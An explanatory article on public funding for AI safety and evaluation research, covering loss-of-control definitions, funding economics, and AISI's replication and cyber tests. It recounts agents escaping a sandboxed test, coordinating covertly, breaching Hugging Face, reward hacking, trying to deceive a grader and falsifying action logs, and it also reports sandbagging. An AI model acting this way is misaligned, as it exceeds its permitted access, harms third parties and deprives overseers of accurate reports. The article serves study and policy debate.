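# Government Funding of AI Safety and Evaluation Research to Reduce the Risk of Losing Control of AI

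## Loss of control and the public bodies that study it

Government funding of AI safety and evaluation research pays for testing advanced AI models independently of the companies that build them, and for finding ways to make such models reliably do what people intend. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced testing institutes in November 2023, and other governments have followed. Supporters, including researchers, officials and some AI companies, give several reasons for the spending. The most ambitious is that it lowers the chance of humans losing control of AI.

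These models are general-purpose, so the same model can write, translate, program and search the web. A model given tools and a goal can also run commands and send messages for hours with little supervision, and is then usually called an agent. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and are known in the field as developers.

### What loss of control means

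Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), which a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, similarly defines it as a situation in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An agent that departs from its instructions and deletes the wrong files does not meet either definition if its user can stop it and restore the files.

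Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on whether regaining control of a system is "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is extremely costly, governments can still contain the system, for instance by cutting off the data centres and networks it runs on. No response helps once regaining control is impossible, so the only useful work is hardening infrastructure beforehand. He also separates adversarial cases, where a system works against the people trying to control it, from accidental ones, where people lose control because they depend on AI or because many systems interact faster than people can follow.

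Gruetzemacher himself notes that the definition is not settled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never explains what control is. Some researchers use a much looser test, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. An event can count as loss of control under this test and still fall far short of the strict one.

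Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a bank, and the system does what that person wants. In loss of control, the harm comes from a system that nobody with authority over it is steering. The two would overlap if somebody deliberately built or instructed a system to escape control, out of malice or from a belief that AI systems ought to be free.

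According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would require three conditions. An AI system would need the ability to undermine control, which includes hiding its behaviour, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It would also need a tendency to use that ability. Finally, people would have to give it the opportunity by deploying it with access to important systems and permission to act on them. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is; some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

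### Evaluation and alignment research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. This requires elicitation, which means prompting, equipping and tuning the model until the test shows its full ability. Without elicitation, a weak result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would finish the task sooner. The two types of evaluation correspond to the first two conditions above. A model that can copy itself to another computer but never does so poses a different problem from one that keeps trying and fails.

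Both kinds of test depend on model access, which is what an outside tester may see and use. It ranges from the public product to versions without safeguards, records of the model's reasoning and models that the developer keeps for itself. In both kinds of test, a model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model raised the possibility that its task was a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

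Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Training can fail to achieve this even when it appears to succeed. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. Researchers in a related field, control, assume that alignment may be incomplete and study how people can supervise and restrain a somewhat misaligned model.

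Evaluation and alignment research reduce risk in different ways. Evaluation detects danger without changing the model, and gives a developer or a government grounds to hold back a release, add safeguards or withhold permissions. Alignment and control research supply methods for preventing the danger, but these protect people only once a developer adopts them. Without such methods, the main remedy for a worrying test result is delay, and researchers need tests to know whether a method works.

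### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capability evaluation in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

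There had been warnings. In May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in training runs were given tasks they could not complete without outside files, and they began leaving requests for one another on the internal server that supplied their software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw an agent doing so. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the server broke down under the agents' activity. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

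A day later, agents in the new runs had found another way to exchange messages and another route to the internet. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. They gained administrator access to one group of connected machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

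Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from end to end. The company did not know whose system it was. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable model, the explanations one would expect for misuse. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced this publicly on 21 July.

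The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the customer content the agents reached was limited to five datasets, whose names suggest a link to the cyber tests.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release,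 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that the site might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues emphasized a different motive. Many of the agents had tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and within hours they had found a way to generate the proof without doing the work. However, in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated grader, which OpenAI had never built, would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the grader, and the attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about how it worked.

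The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined it anyway, writing that it would help the shared effort and that other agents had asked. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their actions. They did this only in small trials and, as far as the investigators could tell, with the grader in mind rather than human overseers.

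The investigators described several limits to these findings. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the earlier training incidents and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators and the company agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact the text. The three investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, misled them, so their count of messages is more reliable than their account of motives.

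In the July incident, agents escaped a test, but this was not an unrecoverable loss of control. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. This was laborious but ordinary security work. The incident does count as a loss of control under the looser definition, because for some days OpenAI was neither predicting nor steering what its agents did.

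The incident is still the strongest evidence so far that control can fail outside a laboratory. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described long autonomous operation as not yet feasible, and had found the relevant abilities only in rudimentary form and in laboratory settings. Hundreds of agents then worked together for days inside another company's live systems. OpenAI stresses that the guardrails on its products would have detected the activity, and Wijk and colleagues think it likely that its cyber safeguards would have blocked many of the steps. That is somewhat reassuring about products on sale, but less so about the models that developers keep for themselves, where the incident began. CyberScoop (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI had concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.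 One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

### What the experiments show

One incident cannot establish how common such behaviour is, but experiments may help. In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 experimental studies. They assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. Three of the authors scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote.

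Overall, they judge loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to grade the quality and direction of the evidence, not to estimate probability. Some studies point towards the danger, but those studies have serious weaknesses. The verdicts on the eight properties are as follows.

| Property | Meaning | Verdict of Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in pursuit of a goal | Weakly plausible |
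| Reward hacking | Scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals without supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Carrying a wrong lesson from training into new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible |
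| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative: two studies that conflict |
| Situational awareness | Having and using knowledge about itself and its circumstances | Weakly implausible |

The last row seems at odds with the studies that found models recognise tests. One reason is that the reviewers could not tell whether a model in those studies had knowledge of itself or was repeating something from its training data. The verdict also depends on the scoring, since stricter scoring changes it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

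Every study fell short on the third question, whether the result would hold in real use. The July incident provides a little of that missing evidence, because the reward hacking and falsified records occurred in live systems and no experimenter had staged them. The review could not consider the incident because it covers only models available up to mid-2025. It also did not assess coordination between agents, which was central in July. However, the review selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still reached only a weak conclusion. It adds that the strongest evidence may never be obtainable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a system replicate freely to see whether it can. It advises governments to keep investing in evaluation, without dismissing the risk or being alarmed by it.

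### The public bodies

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and funds outside research. Its remit includes loss of control, and it lists alignment, control and "autonomy" among its research areas. Autonomy covers whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

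Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the federal standards agency NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become CAISSI. When the department defined the centre's task in 2025, it listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks to focus on. It did not list loss of control, although tests of a model's hacking ability are relevant to that risk.

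The European Commission created the EU AI Office within its own administration in 2024. The office is both a centre of expertise and a regulator, supervising the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its remit explicitly includes loss of control. Uuk and colleagues point out that the code of practice accompanying the Act lists it as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess.

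The international network of institutes grew out of an agreement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. It has no parent body. Its members, which include the British and American institutes and the EU AI Office, compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network addresses loss of control through shared work on testing agents, not as a separate part of its mandate.

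### From money to lower risk

The case for public funding treats knowledge about the dangers of AI as a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so that private buyers pay for too little of it. From there it runs through four links:

1. Public money buys staff, computing power and access to models. Money alone does not secure the last of these, because the models belong to the developers.
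2. The staff turn these resources into test results and safety methods. The results have to be accurate, and the methods have to work on the models that developers are actually building.
3. Developers and governments act on what the researchers find, by changing how they train a model, delaying its release, restricting its use or writing a rule.
4. The risk of losing control falls below what it would have been without the spending. If developers would have done the same work anyway, or if the danger arises where nobody was testing, the money has bought little.

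A failure at any link undoes the effect of the others. OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows how easily the third link can fail, even inside a single company. The monitoring tool worked and the responders identified the agents correctly, but the run continued.

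## Why developers would do too little of this research on their own

The economic case for public money is that developers will spend too little on safety research, because a company pays the full cost of its research and receives only part of the benefit. This can be true even though developers have their own reasons to want safe AI. They lose customers when their products misbehave, and their staff would suffer in a disaster like everybody else.

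### The gap between private and public benefit

Knowledge about how to test or align a model is a public good, and many of the people it protects never buy anything from the developer that paid for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on using insurance to regulate AI developers, also points out that exploratory safety research requires a large upfront investment, and that rivals can then use the results without sharing the cost.

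A few symbols make the argument exact. Let X be everyone's total spending on safety research, p(X) the probability of a disaster at that level of spending, and L the harm a disaster would do, in money. One developer bears only a part of that harm, Lᵢ, through lost sales, lawsuits and the fall in its own value. An extra dollar of research lowers the probability by −p′(X), which is the slope of the curve with its sign reversed. The developer therefore gains −p′(X)Lᵢ from that dollar, and it stops when the gain has fallen to the dollar it costs:

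−p′(X)Lᵢ = 1

Society gains −p′(X)L from the same dollar, so it would stop where

−p′(X)L = 1

If each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the second point lies at a higher level of spending than the first.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that each extra $1 billion halves the probability of disaster and that the developer bears 1% of the harm. The risk that each extra dollar removes is then proportional to the risk that remains. Society has 100 times as much at stake as the developer, so it would keep spending until the remaining risk was 100 times lower. That takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, more halvings, so the developer spends about $6.6 billion less than society would. If the harm is $10 trillion and the probability starts at 10%, the developer spends $2.8 billion and leaves a risk of about 1.4%. Society would spend $9.4 billion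 and leave a risk of about 0.014%.

The shortfall changes slowly with the developer's share of the harm, rising from $3.3 billion if the share is 10% to $10 billion if it is 0.1%. Nobody knows the true share, and it may not be tiny for a very valuable company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at as much as $2 trillion. Its owners could lose all of that, which would be 20% of the harm in the example and would make the shortfall $2.3 billion. If the harm were human extinction, the owners' share of it would be close to zero.

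The example also relies on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that each halving of the risk costs the same amount, which is generous because early discoveries in most fields cost less than later ones. Suppose instead that the first halving costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion, and that the cost keeps doubling. The developer would then stop at about $2 billion and society at about $31 billion, making the shortfall more than four times as large as in the original example. If research reaches a point where more money no longer lowers the risk, both may stop there, and there would be no shortfall.

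The other assumption is that the developer spends something. If the probability of disaster starts at 1% instead of 10%, the developer gets back only about 69 cents from its first dollar of research, so it spends nothing. Society would still want to spend $6.1 billion, and the developer would provide none of it.

Adding more developers does not help. If five companies each bear 1% of the harm, none of them gains from spending more once total spending has reached $2.8 billion, and each would prefer the other four to pay.

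This argument is theoretical, and the evidence for it is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and argued from economic principles and from other industries. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries to estimate the size of the problem. It calculates that even if the risk is as low as the least worried experts believe, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. The paper calls present underinvestment "colossal". However, the calculation assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so it doesn't show how much risk an extra dollar of research would remove.

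### Competition and conflicts of interest

A developer that holds back a model to test it gives its rivals time to win its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments can face the same trade-off if they believe other countries are not taking similar precautions.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models this as a race in which each developer divides its spending between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, but a disaster hurts every developer. Developers that do not bear the full risk have a reason to move money from safety to performance. But they stay safe even in a close race when safety takes little away from performance. This is an argument for public alignment research in particular, because a developer can adopt a method that makes a model safer without making it worse or slower and not fall behind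 in the race. A test result does not reduce the amount of performance a developer must give up for safety.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for investors suggests how strong the competitive pressure is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve itself. Prospectuses customarily list every danger to the business, so the wording may exaggerate the pressure, but it fits the theory.

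Even without competition, developers would have a conflict of interest. A developer that tests its own model decides how hard to look for problems, what counts as a pass and what to publish, and a bad result may prevent a launch. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, said in a 2026 New York Times article that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

Outside assessors may not be independent if the developer pays them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie describe several ways an assessor can come to depend on the company it assesses. It may need the next contract, its staff may own shares in the company, or they may hope for a job there. Koivula and Tlaie cite research showing that such incentives bias financial auditors towards management. Their example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions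 in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI in a milder way, because OpenAI controlled its dates and text.

A government laboratory's main advantage here is that it does not need developers' money. It still has conflicts of interest, because it recruits from the same small pool of people. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Ministers can also interfere with a government laboratory in ways they cannot with a private one.

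### What developers pay for anyway

The strongest evidence against the simple model is that developers employ safety teams and publish their work. They do this partly for commercial reasons. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the returns on its safety investment are unclear but predicts that "the market will reward it", according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* (2026).

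*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when the market would invest in safety. It models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, the firms bargain with it over the fee, and then they add their own safety training. A firm loses money and reputation if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because its fees do not cover the full value of its safety work to others.

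Tsoy reasonably leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, because customers reward the safety they can see. A travel agency soon finds out that a chatbot gives bad advice, but it can't find out that the underlying model would resist being shut down in some rare situation, and it would not pay more for a model that didn't. Brookings bases its whole case for a public tester on visible harms like bad advice, along with weapons and cyberattacks, and dismisses loss of control as a speculative distraction.

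Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and a better product. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats this overlap as a main difficulty in deciding how much computing power to reserve for safety. The overlap also weakens the case for public funding, because developers have good reason to pay for such work themselves, and a government that pays for it may bring forward the systems it is worried about. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of companies' research and incentives, advises funders to be more reluctant about work that does harm as well as good. Public money is therefore likely to achieve most where the research protects many people but does little to help developers sell products.

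Public money may also replace private money. In the example above, developers stop once total spending reaches $2.8 billion, regardless of who paid. If a government contributes $2 billion, developers add only $0.8 billion and the total doesn't change. Public spending would lower the risk only if it exceeded $2.8 billion.

Replacement is unlikely to be so complete in practice. A developer still needs its own product tests because AISI runs different ones, and a public test that uncovers a danger may lead the developer to spend more. The problem is most serious when a government pays for checks that the developer would have run before release anyway.

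### How much each source spends

Nobody publishes a total for safety spending that uses a single definition, and developers' spending is the hardest to measure. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that some safety research relies more on people than on computing power.

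The 6% is a share of research computing, not a dollar amount, and it excludes the computing power that serves customers. The company does not disclose its research spending in its prospectus. At that rate, every $10 billion of research computing would include $600 million for safety. Anthropic's costs already run at tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly for chips and computing, so one developer may be spending as much on safety as all philanthropists did in 2025.

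The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and donors, lists estimates of philanthropic giving by funder. Its rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected total of about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the first total and $1 billion of the second, and its money comes mainly from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some grants appear twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, $350 million, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year.

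*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Philanthropy may have regained the lead, since the giving expected for 2026 is more than three times AISI's total funding. Confirming this would require adding up every country's spending, which is scattered across institutes, research councils and grant programmes. The analysis also includes about $268 million that venture investors have put into safety start-ups and on which they expect a return.

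| Source | Latest figure | What the figure covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 6% of research computing power | Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | One company, and no sum of money |
| Philanthropy | About $550 million in 2025; about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | Best guesses, some double counting, broad definition of safety |
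| Governments | £360 million (about $480 million) for AISI; about $10 million in 2026 for CAISI | Two institutes | Omits grants and other countries; the British sum is not annual |

All of this spending is small compared with the industry's. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, and the $1.8 billion expected from philanthropy is less than 0.2% of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the trillion buys data centres and chips, while safety research mostly needs people and a share of the computing power. The low ratio also does not prove that safety spending is too low, which depends on what more money would achieve.

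### The one-third proposal

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in *Science* that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had made a smaller promise the year before when, according to Gan, it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Because the pledge covered only computing power the company already had, its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more.

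Anthropic reported its 6% two years after the proposal. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the proposed third was a share of budgets and included ethical use. The 6% is also a conservative count, but no plausible adjustment would raise it to a third. Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety, so its rivals probably don't do much better.

By 2026, similar proposals focused on computing power instead of budgets. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Computing power is easier to count than a budget, but Gan points out that telling safety research from capability research is harder, so a developer could meet a quota partly by relabelling work it was already doing.

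A quota also takes computing power away from other uses. Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety reduces the services they get now. Shifting it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but delays the benefits of better models for customers. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. With a starting chance of 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Gan presents these as results of an assumed scenario, not as estimates of real probabilities. They show that a quota could be worth the lost services if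 safety research works about as well as the scenario assumes.

### Other ways to pay

A government laboratory is one of several ways to fund this work. Philanthropy is faster and less constrained. Manifund, a small funder, can make a grant within days, and the investor Jaan Tallinn pays for efforts to restrict AI that a ministry might find awkward to support. But philanthropy relies on a handful of donors who can change their minds, and Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to sustain independent testing. Some of the money is also tied to the industry, as the OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A government laboratory is also better placed to work with secret information, and AISI already shares findings with Britain's national security agencies.

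AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Private research can still protect the public if the right people act on it, but other researchers cannot build on it, which weakens the public-good argument to that extent.

Koivula and Tlaie prefer an industry fund. Each large developer would pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 meant roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund and hire the assessors, so no company would pay its own assessor. Their model is a German inspection association that businesses founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. Such a fund could start without a new law and would grow with the industry. At the same rate, $1 trillion of annual investment would yield $500 million. Its weakness is that membership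 is voluntary, so a developer gains from leaving the others to pay and can withdraw if it dislikes the results.

A levy removes that choice. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, should fund safety research. A levy could fund a government laboratory, and the companies that create the risk would pay for it instead of taxpayers. But it would require legislation and make the laboratory's income depend on the growth of the industry it examines. Its effect on safety is also uncertain, because in the race model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, more expensive computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on how strongly safety responds to the two kinds of spending. Subsidies do not reliably improve safety in that model either, even when they go to the more careful developer, if its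 rivals are nearly as careful.

Compulsory audits would make each developer pay an outside firm to examine its models. The supply of testing could then grow with the number of models, without waiting for a government to hire staff. Anthropic accepts that voluntary disclosure is not enough, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which lists loss of control among the main risks, calls for governments to play "a more substantial role". But stock markets also require audits, and these did not prevent Enron's collapse. Koivula and Tlaie propose replacing assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for listed companies' auditors. Audit firms also need reliable tests, but have little reason to develop them if competitors can copy them. A government laboratory can develop those tests and leave routine testing to auditors.

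Liability changes a developer's incentives more directly than a laboratory can, because it raises Lᵢ. If the courts made the developer in the worked example bear 10% of the harm instead of 1%, half the shortfall would disappear, and no official would have to decide which research to fund. But liability fails in the cases that matter most here, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, victims have to trace the harm to the company, and after an unrecoverable loss of control there may be nobody left to sue.

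Compulsory insurance would partly fill the gap by making developers pay for the risk in advance. Insurers could charge less to developers that accept credible testing, although Koivula and Tlaie warn that worldwide, systemic risks are hard to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers, in which compulsory membership would in effect make them pay jointly for safety research. The paper still treats public grants as essential for exploratory work.

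## Testing what a model is able to do

Auditors, insurers and regulators would all need reliable tests of AI models. AISI studied more than 30 leading models in its first two years. Much of this work consists of capability evaluations, including tests of abilities a model would need to escape human control.

### How an institute builds a test

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) explains that the institute's autonomous systems team starts from a scenario in which something goes badly wrong, using methods borrowed from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the failures that could have led to it. The team also asks developers which controls they use now and expect to use later, since a dangerous model would have to get past them.

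In one scenario, a model copies itself onto computers that its developer does not control, so switching off the original no longer stops it. The team breaks this scenario down into the abilities it requires, then breaks those down further until each is small enough to test. The model would need its own weights (the numbers produced by training that are required to run it), money, computers to run on, and a way to stay on them without being shut down. Some abilities matter in many scenarios, such as breaking into networks, which could help a model escape, and doing AI research, which could speed up the development of more powerful successors.

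The team then builds tasks that require these abilities. It runs them in a sandbox and, where it can, simulates outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers. In one task, a model must secretly copy a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, and a second AI model watches for signs of theft.

Elicitation comes next, and AISI has a separate team for it. Among other things, the team improves the model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long job in steps. In cyber tests, human specialists also work with the model to find out how little help it needs to finish a task.

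A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so AISI usually runs each task ten times. It works out the success rate for each task and averages these rates. The uncertainty in the average is the standard error,

SEM = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and n is the number of tasks. Suppose there are 11 tasks and s is 35 percentage points. The standard error is then about 11 points, so a model that scores 60% could easily have scored 50% or 70% on a similar set of tasks. Running the same 11 tasks more often would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few of them.

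AISI also compares models with people, either by giving experts the same questions or by measuring how long people need to complete a task. It reports the results to the developer and the government, then publishes some of them. It withholds details of the most dangerous tasks to avoid helping attackers, but this also prevents other scientists from repeating those tests.

### Copying itself

AISI treats self-replication as one of the abilities a model would need before humans could lose control of it. Its test suite, RepliBench, contains 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto the new computers, and remaining on them. In some tasks, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

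The main results are in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on other computers and remain there.

To escape in practice, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Its chances would be higher if it could retry after a failure, and lower if a failure alerted someone.

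AISI concludes from these tests that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, and that a developer can use this as evidence that the model is safe. But a model that passes them all may still fail in the real world, where services are harder to deceive than simulations. Treating failure as evidence of safety also assumes that AISI has thought of every route to replication, and OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet in July, soon after the company had made repairs.

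The rise to 60% therefore weakens the evidence that models are unable to replicate, but it does not show that they can. The result is also old for this field. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute published the Trends Report on 18 December 2025 as its first public overview of two years of testing. The report's replication results end in the third quarter of 2025, before any of the models in AISI's 2026 cyber tests were publicly available.

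AISI also gives models simplified AI research tasks, but the report has more detail on ordinary software engineering. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. Writing software is a large part of AI research, but these tasks were well defined, and researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

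### Breaking into networks

AISI has more recent and more striking results on hacking. It tests models on short tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single system, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself.

The Trends Report found that models did poorly on ranges. AISI reported results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the three, but they rarely completed the other two.

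Another range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and AISI deliberately built in a route to the goal. The range is difficult because the model must plan and carry out so many steps without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had solved before. This improvement between versions is a problem for anyone who relies on tests before release, because the results can go out of date when a model is updated under the same name.

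AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, protected internal traffic, and software that automatically defends individual machines. The model had to obtain a credential belonging to the research section's administrator, and AISI gave it no hints. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI did not plant a route to the goal and that the NCSC's review did not find a complete one.

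AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded. The table compares their results with those from the spring.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
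| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

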